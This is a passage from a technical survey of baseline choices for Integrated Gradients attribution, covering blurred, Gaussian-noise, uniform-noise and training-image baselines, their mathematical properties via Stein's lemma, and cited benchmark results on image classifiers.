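$$\phi_i^{\text{Blur IG}}(x) = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial f\big(x^{(t)}\big)}{\partial x^{(t)}_i}\; \frac{\partial x^{(t)}_i}{\partial t}\, dt .$$

Blurring an image spreads brightness the way heat spreads through a metal plate, following the same equation, $\partial x^{(t)}/\partial t = \frac{1}{4}\nabla^2 x^{(t)}$. Blur IG therefore multiplies the gradient at each stage by an edge map of the blurred image. The edge map changes from broad outlines to fine texture as the blur decreases.

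This lets Blur IG show the scale at which a network recognises something. With an ImageNet classifier, Xu and colleagues found that most of the attribution for "steel arch bridge" built up as the blur width fell from 6 to 3 pixels. For "Maltese dog" it built up between 3 and 0, probably because dog breeds differ in fine details. The objects fill similar shares of their photographs, so size alone does not explain the difference. In the straight-line method, a baseline with $\sigma_b = 3$ would remove most of the evidence for the dog but leave much of the evidence for the bridge.

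Xu and colleagues' main argument for Blur IG is that blurring only destroys features, so the map can't highlight something that was never in the image. They rely on a condition called causality, which requires that as the blur grows, spots brighter than their surroundings don't get brighter and spots darker than their surroundings don't get darker. The Gaussian blur is the only smoothing filter that meets this condition along with some natural requirements, such as treating all directions alike. Fading an image to black breaks the condition because dark spots get darker, and fading it into noise breaks it by creating new spots. A straight line from the image to a blurred copy also breaks it, because a faint speck in a dark gap between two bright areas gets brighter along the line as it approaches the blurred copy, which is bright there.

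The condition concerns only the images, so it doesn't guarantee that the network responds sensibly to them. Most classifiers rarely see heavily blurred photographs in training, and Xu and colleagues' examples show predictions passing through other classes as the blur increases. For a violin recording, which the network processes as a picture of its sound frequencies, the prediction moved to "synthesizer", "singing bowl", "sine wave" and finally "silence". They consider such changes natural because the sounds do become smoother.

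They tested this naturalness by taking the last wrong label the network gave before it settled on the right one, and measuring the distance between the two labels in WordNet, a tree of related concepts. The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a random baseline. A test of whether the improvement was larger than 0.25 only just reached significance.

### The parameter that Blur IG keeps

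Xu and colleagues also say that Blur IG removes the need for a baseline. In theory the path starts at an infinite blur, but in practice it has to start at a finite width, which the user still has to choose. Xu and colleagues advise making it large enough to leave no information in the image.

An infinite blur has the colour problem too. For a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the path doesn't matter and Blur IG gives exactly the same scores as IG with the image's mean colour as the baseline. The same holds for any function that is a sum of one-pixel functions, by the result of Ward and colleagues in the first section. The two methods differ only when pixels interact, as they do in real networks.

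In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) ran Blur IG on 224-pixel images and reduced the maximum blur width, where the path starts, from the software library's default of 50 to 10, because 50 did worse on every measure they reported. Their insertion and deletion tests favor 10 because they fill removed pixels from an image blurred at that width. But 10 also did better on the share of positive attribution that falls inside the object's outline, a measure that uses no fill.

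Numerical error is one possible reason. Xu and colleagues space their steps evenly in $t$. With 50 steps and a maximum blur width of 50, the least blurred image at which they evaluate the gradient has a blur width of about 7, so the sum skips the whole range in which the dog and the bridge became recognisable. With a maximum of 10, 18 of the 50 steps fall in that range. Spacing the steps evenly in blur width would put 6 steps in that range with a maximum of 50, and 30 steps with a maximum of 10.

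### How well the blurred methods do

Separate tests of Blur IG give different results. Murphy and Shrestha ranked pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and measured how much faster the model's output rose when they restored pixels in that order than when they removed them. On a ResNet-50 classifier, Blur IG scored 0.199, the best of eight methods, against 0.080 for IG with an all-zeros baseline. When they ranked only pixels with positive scores, Blur IG scored 0.085 and IG scored 0.076. So Blur IG was good at finding influential pixels but little better than IG at distinguishing evidence for a label from evidence against it.

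Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared the same two methods on six ImageNet networks, with 200 steps each. In the test that restores pixels in order of rank, Blur IG beat IG with a black baseline on three networks and lost on three. Its largest loss was on DeiT3, where it scored 0.528 against IG's 0.644.

Their test on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images made of known parts, was less favourable to Blur IG. One measure checks whether the map moves towards the right parts when the label to be explained changes. On three networks, Blur IG scored between 0.49 and 0.58, while IG scored between 0.91 and 0.98. A random map would score about 0.5, so Blur IG's maps hardly depended on the label, as one would expect if they mostly traced outlines. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine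 Feature Attribution*, likewise found that Blur IG's maps closely followed silhouettes.

Kim and colleagues also provide a rare test of the blurred baseline with the ordinary straight path. They used 500 ImageNet images and a ResNet-18 classifier, and scored each method by its insertion score minus its deletion score. IG scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. In their main comparison on the same network, Blur IG with a maximum width of 35 scored 0.312. The straight path from a blurred image did nearly as well as Blur IG, without blurring the image again at every step. Much of Blur IG's advantage over black-baseline IG in this test may come from its blurred starting point.

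The baseline seems to matter less for a method that doesn't multiply by the difference between the input and the baseline. Myana and colleagues' method divides up each change in the output according to the size of the gradients alone. When they replaced its black baseline with a blurred one, using a single blur setting, its scores for restoring pixels fell by only about 2% on both networks they tried. The maps still changed, and on one network their overlap with the object dropped by about a quarter.

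### The missing comparison of blur widths

Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of blur widths for the straight-line method. Sturmfels and colleagues let readers change the width with a slider, but their ablation tests used only $\sigma_b = 20$, which they called somewhat arbitrary. Kim and colleagues compared a blurred baseline with two constant colours, but did not compare blur widths. Murphy and Shrestha's choice between widths of 10 and 50 comes closest to a sweep, but it concerns Blur IG, where a wider blur also puts the steps further apart.

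The blur should be wide enough that the network no longer recognises the object, which takes one model evaluation per width to check. If the blurred image still gets a high score for the label, IG has little score difference to attribute. The blur should also be wide compared with the smooth parts of the object, or the centres of those parts will get attributions near zero. A blur that meets both conditions may be so wide that the baseline is nearly a plain image of the average colour, especially when the object fills the frame, and then it has little advantage over using that plain image.

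## The Gaussian-noise baseline and the size of the noise

Random noise can also hide the detail in an image, by raising or lowering each pixel's value independently of the others. Heavy noise can hide a goldfinch as well as a heavy blur can, and it never leaves a single flat colour.

The noise level $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel, in units of pixel intensity. Papers often write both the noise level and the blur width as $\sigma$, but the noise level is measured in intensity and the blur width in pixels. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), noise with $\sigma_n = 0.1$ typically changes a pixel's value by about a tenth of the range.

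### Two baselines with one name

Two different baselines are called "Gaussian". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses a noisy copy of the input, an idea taken from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

The other kind replaces the input with noise that has the same mean and variance as the training data. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, used it alongside an all-zeros baseline on a network that detects depression from EEG recordings. They wanted a baseline with the overall statistics of a real recording but none of its patterns over time.

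Šarčević and Frid rescaled each electrode's signal to have mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data, so their Gaussian noise is centered on the all-zeros baseline. In a linear model, IG averaged over many such noise baselines gives the same scores as IG with the all-zeros baseline. Šarčević and Frid found that the ranking of electrodes changed little with the baseline, but that check compared zero with what they describe as a subject-specific baseline, so the finding may not apply to the noise.

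Suppose the training data in the two-pixel example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 3x_2$ at $(0.8, 0.6)$, have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. The average of $x_1'^2$ over noise with the same mean and standard deviation is $0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29$, so $x_1$ scores $0.64 - 0.29 = 0.35$ and $x_2$ scores $3 \times (0.6 - 0.5) = 0.3$. Both scores are positive because both pixels are brighter than average.

Noise around the input gives a very different result. The user also has to choose $\sigma_n$, which the training data determine in the other case. From here on, "the Gaussian baseline" means noise around the input.

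### What the Gaussian baseline measures

Write the baseline as $x' = x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise. The difference $x - x'$ is then $-\varepsilon$, and the point at position $\alpha$ on the path is $x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon$. With $t = 1 - \alpha$, which is also uniform between 0 and 1, EG becomes

$$\phi_i^{EG}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,\,t}\left[\varepsilon_i\, \frac{\partial f(x + t\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

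Sturmfels and colleagues omit the minus sign from this formula. The error does not affect their plots, which show absolute values, but in a signed map it would flip the sign of every score. The scores would then add up to the average output over the baselines minus the output at the input, instead of the reverse.

If the gradient were the same everywhere, this average would be zero, because the noise is positive as often as negative. A feature can only get a non-zero score if its gradient changes as the noise changes. Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian noise, makes this exact. For a smooth function $g$,

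$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i\, g(\varepsilon)] = \sigma_n^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial g(\varepsilon)}{\partial \varepsilon_i}\right].$$

Let $g(\varepsilon)$ be the gradient $\partial f(x + t\varepsilon)/\partial x_i$. By the chain rule, differentiating it with respect to $\varepsilon_i$ gives $t$ times the second derivative of $f$, so

$$\phi_i^{EG}(x) = -\sigma_n^2 \int_0^1 t\; \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[\frac{\partial^2 f(x + t\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i^2}\right] dt \;\approx\; -\frac{\sigma_n^2}{2}\, \frac{\partial^2 f(x)}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

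The approximation holds for small noise, where the second derivative stays close to its value at $x$ and the integral of $t$ is 1/2.

The Gaussian baseline therefore measures curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes. Every feature of a linear model scores zero, whatever its weight. In the running example the second derivatives are 2 and 0, so $x_1$ scores $-\sigma_n^2$ and $x_2$, which had the larger score with a black baseline, scores 0. The score of $x_1$ is negative because the function curves upwards, so noise in $x_1$ raises the output on average. It doesn't mean that $x_1$ lowered the output.

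The product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ is a more extreme example. At $(1, 1)$, a black baseline splits the credit equally between the two features, but the Gaussian baseline gives both zero because the function has no curvature in either feature alone.

Completeness still holds. When a network is confident about a photograph, noise usually lowers its confidence, so the scores usually add up to a positive number. The map shows how much the noise in each pixel lowers the output, which can be very different from how much the pixel contributed to the output.

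The baseline also stays close to the input, so saturation becomes a problem again. For the one-variable network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, the Gaussian baseline with $\sigma_n = 0.3$ gives a score of about 0.00003 instead of 1, because the function is flat above 1 and the noise rarely takes $x$ below that.

### Networks made of straight pieces

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the pieces meet. The formula above therefore seems to give zero for every pixel.

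Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, deal with the same difficulty in a method for measuring how pairs of features interact. They replace the network with a smoothed version, its average output over noisy copies of the input:

$$h_s(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \delta)\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I).$$

This function is smooth even where $f$ has kinks. Torop and colleagues prove that averaging the noise times the gradient of $f$, and dividing by $s^2$, gives the second derivatives of $h_s$. The proof needs only a limit on how steep $f$ can be, which ReLU networks satisfy. At position $t$ on the path, the noise has standard deviation $s = t\sigma_n$, so EG with a Gaussian baseline becomes

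$$\phi_i^{EG}(x) = -\int_0^{\sigma_n} s\, \frac{\partial^2 h_s(x)}{\partial x_i^2}\, ds .$$

Raising $\sigma_n$ from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore keeps everything in the 0.1 map and adds the curvature that appears at noise levels between 0.1 and 0.2.

A kink contributes little to the score when its distance from the input is large compared with the noise size $\sigma_n$. For example, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has a kink at 0. For an input of 0.3, the score is about −0.00004 at $\sigma_n = 0.1$, −0.001 at 0.15 and −0.025 at 0.3. For an input exactly at the kink, it is about $-0.4\,\sigma_n$.

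For a function of one feature, the score is the function minus a blurred copy of itself. This is like subtracting a blurred baseline from an image, except that the blur is over brightness instead of position. If the output rises and falls as a pixel gets brighter, the score at $\sigma_n = 0.1$ keeps 99% of a wave that repeats every 0.2 units of brightness and 18% of one that repeats every 1 unit. With a Gaussian baseline, the score therefore keeps more of the fine wiggles in the network's response than of its broad trends.

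### The relation to SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Sarpong and Commey explain that the result is exactly the gradient of the smoothed function $h_{\sigma_n}$. This holds only if the average keeps the signs, because averaging absolute values gives a map that is not the gradient of any smoothed function. SmoothGrad multiplies the gradient of a wave that repeats every $p$ units of brightness by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma_n^2/p^2}$, so it removes the fine wiggles that the Gaussian baseline keeps.

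Sturmfels and colleagues nevertheless describe the two methods as quite similar. They compare EG with a variant of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the noisy image, and they list two differences. SmoothGrad multiplies by $x + \varepsilon$ where EG multiplies by the noise alone, and SmoothGrad evaluates the gradient only at the noisy copy, while EG evaluates it all along the path. Stein's lemma shows how much the first difference matters:

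$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x_i + \varepsilon_i)\, \frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right] = x_i\, \frac{\partial h_{\sigma_n}(x)}{\partial x_i} + \sigma_n^2\, \frac{\partial^2 h_{\sigma_n}(x)}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The second term is a curvature term like the one in EG, but for small noise it is twice as large and has the opposite sign. The missing minus sign in the printed formula hides this reversal. The first term, the input times the smoothed gradient, has no counterpart in EG and is usually much the larger of the two. With $\sigma_n = 0.2$, the running example gives:

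| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1.6 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad multiplied by the noisy input | 1.36 | 1.8 |
| EG with a Gaussian baseline | −0.04 | 0 |

### Why SmoothGrad maps look smooth

Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that the link explains why SmoothGrad's maps look clean. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so once a network has used one pixel, the next adds little information. Independent noise breaks this relationship, so the network can no longer rely on one pixel out of a group. Credit would then spread over the group, making the map look less speckled.

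Adding independent noise to each pixel smooths the scores for some functions. Suppose a network takes the larger of two neighbouring pixels, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, with values 0.60 and 0.58. The plain gradient gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, although the pixels are almost identical. SmoothGrad with independent noise of $\sigma_n = 0.1$ gives them 0.56 and 0.44, because the noise often makes $x_2$ the larger. If the noise shifted both pixels by the same amount, $x_1$ would always be larger and the scores would stay at 1 and 0. EG with the Gaussian baseline gives both pixels the same score, about −0.023.

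Independent noise can't smooth a map by itself. For a linear function whose weights alternate between 1 and −1 across neighbouring pixels, SmoothGrad returns exactly that checkerboard at any noise level. The noise helps only where the gradient changes over the range of inputs that the noise samples.

Much of the speckle probably comes from gradients that change rapidly with small changes to the image, and averaging cancels those changes. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) provide evidence for this by comparing ordinary classifiers with robust ones, trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the image. The robust networks' gradient maps showed the outlines of objects without any added noise. Both kinds of network were given the same photographs, so correlation between pixels cannot alone explain the speckle.

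Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, dispute that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. They show that with enough samples its output is roughly the plain gradient plus a series of higher derivatives multiplied by powers of $\sigma_n$. They see no term in the series that corresponds to smoothing.

But a series of this kind is what smoothing looks like when written as a Taylor expansion. Its first two terms are

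$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\sigma_n^2}{2}\,\nabla^2 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

just as a slightly blurred image is the image plus $\sigma_b^2/2$ times its Laplacian. SmoothGrad does smooth the gradient, but it does so across possible inputs. It doesn't average neighbouring pixels of the map, as the checkerboard shows.

### Truncated and clamped noise

Adding noise can push a pixel below black or above white. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, measured how often this happens with SmoothGrad when $\sigma_n$ is 20% of the pixel range. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range, and every image had at least one such value.

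Software can bring out-of-range pixel values back in two ways. Truncation redraws the noise until the pixel falls in the valid range. Clamping sets anything below black to black and anything above white to white. The two methods behave very differently when the noise is large.

Truncated noise approaches uniform noise with increasing $\sigma_n$, as Sturmfels and colleagues point out for their Gaussian baseline. A very wide bell curve is almost flat between 0 and 1, so every shade becomes almost equally likely. For a pixel of 0.8 with $\sigma_n = 1$, black is 73% as likely as 0.8. Clamped noise instead concentrates at black and white. For the same pixel and $\sigma_n$, 42% of the draws become pure white and 21% pure black. As the noise grows further, each pixel of the baseline becomes black or white with equal probability.

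Sturmfels and colleagues used $\sigma_n = 1$ in their ablation tests. If their pixel values ran from 0 to 1, their Gaussian baseline was nearly the same as their uniform one. On a scale from −1 to 1, the difference would be larger. For a pixel with value 0.6 on that scale, black would be 28% as likely as the pixel's own value.

Both corrections also undo the result that the Gaussian baseline ignores slopes. Once the noise has to stay in range, a bright pixel gets darker baselines on average and a dark pixel gets brighter ones. The average difference from the baseline is then no longer zero, and the gradient starts to count. The running example shows the effect:

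| Noise | $x_1$, $\sigma_n = 0.2$ | $x_2$, $\sigma_n = 0.2$ | $x_1$, very large $\sigma_n$ | $x_2$, very large $\sigma_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | −0.04 | 0 | $-\sigma_n^2$ | 0 |
| Truncated | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Clamped | −0.004 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

At $\sigma_n = 0.2$, truncation changes the score of $x_1$ from negative to positive. Anyone who reports a map made with a Gaussian baseline should therefore give the noise size and say how the software handled the limits.

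Zhou and colleagues avoid out-of-range values by giving each pixel its own noise level, proportional to its distance from the nearer limit. With their recommended setting, a mid-grey pixel gets $\sigma_n = 0.22$ and a pixel with value 0.8 gets 0.09. They designed this for SmoothGrad, and it would not suit a baseline because pure black and pure white pixels would get no noise, which would bring back the colour blind spot for both colours.

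They blame the out-of-range values for the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps after many samples. But their 12.62% figure only measures how common unusual inputs are, so it doesn't show how much of the speckle those inputs cause.

### How much noise to add

The usual advice comes from *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced the method. In its comparison of several ImageNet photographs, noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave maps that were sharp but kept the structure of the image, though the best level varied from image to image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which traces a classifier's decisions back to pixels in its training images, settled on 5% to 20%. Both ranges were chosen by eye, for averaged gradients.

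Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain why the noise level can change the map so much. They analyse a version of SmoothGrad that averages the squared gradient. Taking the gradient amplifies fast oscillations in the network's response and adding noise suppresses them, so together they let through a band of frequencies that depends on the noise level. In one dimension, the oscillations that get through best repeat about every $8.9\,\sigma_n$ units of brightness. Less noise moves the band towards faster oscillations, so two noise levels show different parts of the network's behaviour. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the resulting maps can contradict each other.

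They propose multiplying the average squared gradient by $\sigma_n^{5/2}$ and choosing the noise level where the product peaks. This level can be chosen for a whole dataset, one image or a single pixel. At that level the filter overlaps most with the frequencies in the classifier. They note that this recovers the most information about the classifier, whether or not a person would consider it relevant. They also propose combining maps from several noise levels.

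*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) contains the closest thing to a noise sweep for the Gaussian baseline. SmoothTaylor multiplies the difference between the input and a noisy copy by the gradient at the noisy copy, then averages over copies. This is EG with a Gaussian baseline, except that every gradient is taken at the noisy end of the path. By Stein's lemma, the SmoothTaylor score is $-\sigma_n^2$ times the second derivative of $h_{\sigma_n}$. For small noise that is twice the EG score, so the running example gives $-2\sigma_n^2$ and 0. The paper's theorem linking SmoothTaylor to SmoothGrad also drops the minus sign.

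They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images and two classifiers. For each map, they replaced the highest-scoring 15-by-15-pixel patches with random values, one after another, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's output as it fell. A smaller area means the map highlighted more influential patches. The table gives results for 100 samples per map.

| $\sigma_n$ | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 |
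|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 23.45 | 23.00 |
| 0.01 | 23.90 | 23.46 |
| 0.1 | 22.03 | 21.44 |
| 0.3 | 21.24 | 20.83 |
| 0.5 | 21.25 | 21.00 |
| 1 | 21.88 | 22.16 |
| 2 | 23.54 | 24.48 |

The noise levels apply to rescaled pixel values. With the usual ImageNet scaling (about −2.12 to 2.64), the best levels, 0.3 and 0.5, are 6% and 11% of the range. SmoothTaylor with too little or too much noise was no better than IG with the simplest baseline, all zeros, which scored 23.63 and 22.87. The maps became less speckled as the noise increased to 1, but on ResNet152 they became more speckled again at 2.

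Goh and colleagues attribute the failure of tiny noise to the piecewise linearity of ReLU networks. The gradient is constant within each linear piece, so noise that stays inside one piece produces no gradient variation to average out. The curvature formula also gives a true score of zero there, so the computed map is only sampling error multiplied by the gradient. Even for a smooth function, the score shrinks in proportion to $\sigma_n^2$ and the sampling error only in proportion to $\sigma_n$, so small noise needs many more samples.

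The size of these pieces differs between images, so Goh and colleagues also searched for the best noise level for each image. This lowered the areas to 19.55 and 19.30, from 21.19 and 20.79 for the best fixed level with the same number of samples. But the search minimised the same area used in the comparison, so its result could not be worse on that measure than the level it started from.

### Ordinary and robust networks

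Bansal and colleagues asked how much SmoothGrad maps change when the user changes the settings. They used GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a robust version of each, with 1,735 ImageNet images that all four networks classified correctly. The robust networks are less accurate, at 51% and 56% on the ImageNet validation images, compared with 69% and 76% for the standard versions.

To test the effect of the noise level, they compared each image's map at $\sigma_n = 0.2$ with its maps at 0.1 and 0.3. The ordinary networks' maps changed much more than the robust networks' did. The average rank correlation between maps was 2.5 times as high for robust GoogLeNet as for ordinary GoogLeNet. In the photograph where the two kinds of ResNet differed most, more noise made the ordinary network's map noisier and the robust network's map smoother. These comparisons measured only how similar the maps were, so they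 don't show which noise level gives the most accurate map.

To test the effect of the number of samples, they fixed the noise at 0.15 and compared maps made with 50 samples, the usual setting, with maps made with 100, 200, 500 and 800. They measured similarity with SSIM, an index that is 1 for identical pictures. They also measured each map's error in locating the object, and how much that error varied for a single image as the number of samples changed.

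| Network | Average similarity to the 50-sample map | Localisation error | Typical variation for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Robust GoogLeNet | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The average error is almost the same for all four networks, but for a single image it varies two to three times as much in the ordinary networks. An average over a dataset can therefore hide large changes in individual explanations. The similarities also conflict with the claim in *SmoothGrad* that maps change little after 50 samples, which was based on looking at the maps. Bansal and colleagues agree that the maps look stable, even though the pixel values keep changing.

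They also found that smoothing can make different networks' maps look alike. As they raised the number of samples from 0 to 800, the ordinary ResNet's SmoothGrad maps became up to 1.4 times more similar to the robust ResNet's plain gradient maps. The same happened when they averaged IG over up to 100 runs, each with its own baseline, and compared the result with the robust network's gradient multiplied by the input. They warn that a user could wrongly conclude that the two networks work the same way, or that the ordinary one is robust.

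This warning is fair, but the growing similarity is not necessarily an error, because SmoothGrad explains the smoothed function $h_{\sigma_n}$, and a smoothed ordinary network may really respond more like a robust one. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the map as a description of the original network.

### Stability against fidelity

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, study how adding more noise affects the stability and fidelity of saliency maps. A map is stable if it changes little when the network is trained on different data, and faithful if it stays close to the unsmoothed map. They prove that as $\sigma_n$ grows, an upper bound on SmoothGrad's stability error falls towards zero, while an upper bound on its fidelity error rises in proportion to $\sigma_n$.

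Experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and on ImageNet used pairs of networks trained on separate halves of the data. As the noise grew, the two networks' maps for the same image moved steadily closer to each other and further from the unsmoothed maps.

Part of the first effect comes from the smoothing itself. If a network's output always lies between $-B$ and $B$, the slope of its smoothed version cannot exceed about $0.8B/\sigma_n$ in any direction. More noise lowers this limit, so two maps can move closer in absolute distance simply because their scores shrink.

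Ye and Farnia also compared the highest-ranked pixels, a measure that doesn't depend on the size of the scores. They used noise of 15% of the pixel range, 100 samples and two ResNet-50 networks, each trained on its own 500,000 ImageNet images. For plain gradients, the overlap between the two networks' top 500 pixels rose from 0.061 to 0.122 (1 is perfect agreement). For IG it rose from 0.085 to 0.163, so the maps shared roughly 140 of their top 500 pixels instead of roughly 80. Noise therefore improved agreement on which pixels ranked highest, although most of the top pixels still differed.

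The overlap also rose for networks with different architectures or training recipes. SSIM usually rose too, but for IG maps from the Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T networks it fell from 0.268 to 0.242.

Ye and Farnia conclude that the right noise level depends on the purpose. Someone who uses a network to find a pattern in medical images wants a map that would change little if the network were retrained, while someone who wants to know why one network misclassified an image should stay closer to the original map.

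Their smoothed IG also differs from EG with a Gaussian baseline. It adds noise to copies of the image, computes an ordinary IG map for each copy against a fixed baseline, and averages the maps. As the noise shrinks, smoothed IG tends to the ordinary IG map and SmoothGrad tends to the plain gradient, but EG with a Gaussian baseline tends to zero everywhere. The trade-off therefore doesn't apply to EG, because there is no unsmoothed map for it to be faithful to. The advice to use 10% to 20% noise doesn't apply either, because it came from maps of averaged gradients. Myana and colleagues included a Gaussian baseline among the twelve they tried with their own variant of IG, and its effect on their scores depended on the network.

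## Uniform noise and training images as baselines

Uniform noise and training-image baselines don't depend on the input, unlike a Gaussian baseline, which stays close to it. In a uniform baseline, each pixel is an independent random value, with every shade from black to white equally likely, so the image looks like television static. A training-image baseline is a photograph picked at random from the training set.

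Sturmfels and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, tried uniform noise because the blurred baseline favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. In a uniform noise baseline, a pixel's value doesn't depend on the pixels around it.

### Blind spots in random places

A single uniform noise baseline still leaves blind spots, but in random places. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel value has about a 10% chance of falling within 0.05 of its baseline value and so receiving almost no attribution. In a 299 × 299 grey image, this would affect roughly 8,900 of the 89,401 pixels. In a colour image of the same size, only about 89 pixels would disappear from the map, because all three channel values have to be close to the baseline.

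A bigger problem is that the noise can change the sign of a score. In the running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 3x_2$ at $(0.8, 0.6)$, the score of $x_2$ is $3(0.6 - x'_2)$, which is 1.8 if the baseline pixel is black and −1.2 if it is white. The score is negative for 40% of draws, so a map made with one noise image partly reflects the noise.

Averaging over many baselines fixes this, because each draw has different blind spots. The average of $x_1'^2$ over uniform noise is 1/3, so $x_1$ scores $0.64 - 0.333 = 0.307$, and $x_2$ scores $3 \times (0.6 - 0.5) = 0.300$. The score of $x_2$ from a single baseline has a standard deviation of 0.87, almost three times its average. Averaging over 100 baselines reduces it to 0.09.

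With a black baseline, $x_1$ scored 0.64 and $x_2$ scored 1.8, almost three times as much. With uniform noise, their scores are nearly equal, because $x_2$ is much brighter than black but only a little brighter than the average noise pixel.

### Linear models respond only to the average baseline

For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient for feature $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so EG becomes

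$$\phi_i^{EG}(x) = w_i\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i]\big).$$

The formula depends on the baselines only through their average, so uniform noise gives the same scores as a mid-grey image, and the training set gives the same scores as its mean image. If the software rescales pixels so that the training mean is zero, a single all-zeros input gives the same scores as the whole training set.

Correlation between features makes no difference either. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) gives an example with $f = x_1 + x_2$, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the two are always equal. Averaging over random baselines gives $x_1$ a score of $x_1 - \frac{1}{2}$, the same as if the features were independent.

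So in a linear model, averaging over baselines moves the blind spot to the average value, where a pixel scores zero however large its weight. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates this with a linear model whose features include height, weight and gender. With the mean as baseline, a person of average height and weight gets a score of zero for both. The mean also has an advantage here, because the score for being male doesn't depend on which gender is coded as 0, whereas with a fixed baseline it is 0 under one coding and −10 under the other.

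In a neural network, the gradient varies from one baseline to the next. The contributions from baselines darker and brighter than a pixel therefore need not cancel, so a pixel of average brightness can still get a score. Black pixels, such as those of the killer whale, differ from uniform noise by half the brightness range on average, so they can now get a score too.

The attributions for a curved function such as $x_1^2$ also depend on the spread of the baselines. The table includes the hypothetical training set (pixel mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.2) from the Gaussian noise section.

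| Baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.64 | 1.80 |
| Mid-grey | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Training images | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Uniform noise | 0.307 | 0.300 |

The score of $x_1$ is lower than with a mid-grey baseline by the variance of the baseline pixel, which is 0.04 for the training images and 0.083 for uniform noise. Independent noise with the training set's mean and variance gives the same scores as the training images, because the running example treats the two pixels separately, so their correlation doesn't affect the scores.

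### Where correlation between pixels matters

Correlation starts to matter when the model combines pixels. Take $f = x_1 x_2$. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, the gradient for $x_1$ is the current value of $x_2$, which averages $(x_2 + x'_2)/2$. So IG gives $x_1$ a score of $(x_1 - x'_1)(x_2 + x'_2)/2$. Write $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the average baseline values. Averaging the score over baselines gives

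$$\phi_1^{EG}(x) = \frac{(x_1 - m_1)(x_2 + m_2)}{2} - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x'_1, x'_2)}{2}.$$

The covariance is zero for independent noise, so replacing that noise with training images that have the same means subtracts half the images' covariance from the scores of both $x_1$ and $x_2$.

The covariance between neighbouring pixels in a photograph is almost as large as their variance. With mean 0.5 and a covariance of 0.04, the input $(0.8, 0.6)$ gets scores of 0.145 and 0.045 with training images as baselines, and 0.165 and 0.065 with independent noise. The correlation lowers the larger score by 12% and the smaller one by 31%. The gap between them stays the same, but their ranks could change in a model with other features.

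Sturmfels and colleagues argue for using training images as baselines because noise treats pixels as independent, which they are not in photographs. Supervised learning already assumes that training and test images come from the same distribution, so that distribution can also represent a pixel whose value is unknown.

The formula supports part of this argument. Assuming that pixels are independent doesn't change the scores when the model adds up separate effects of single pixels, but it changes each pixel's score by half the covariance when the model multiplies two pixels. Image classifiers detect edges and textures by combining many pixels, so for them the difference could be large. Gaussian noise can also capture correlations between pixels. If it has the same means and covariances as the training images, it gives exactly the same scores as they do for any quadratic function, so real images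 have an advantage only for more complicated functions.

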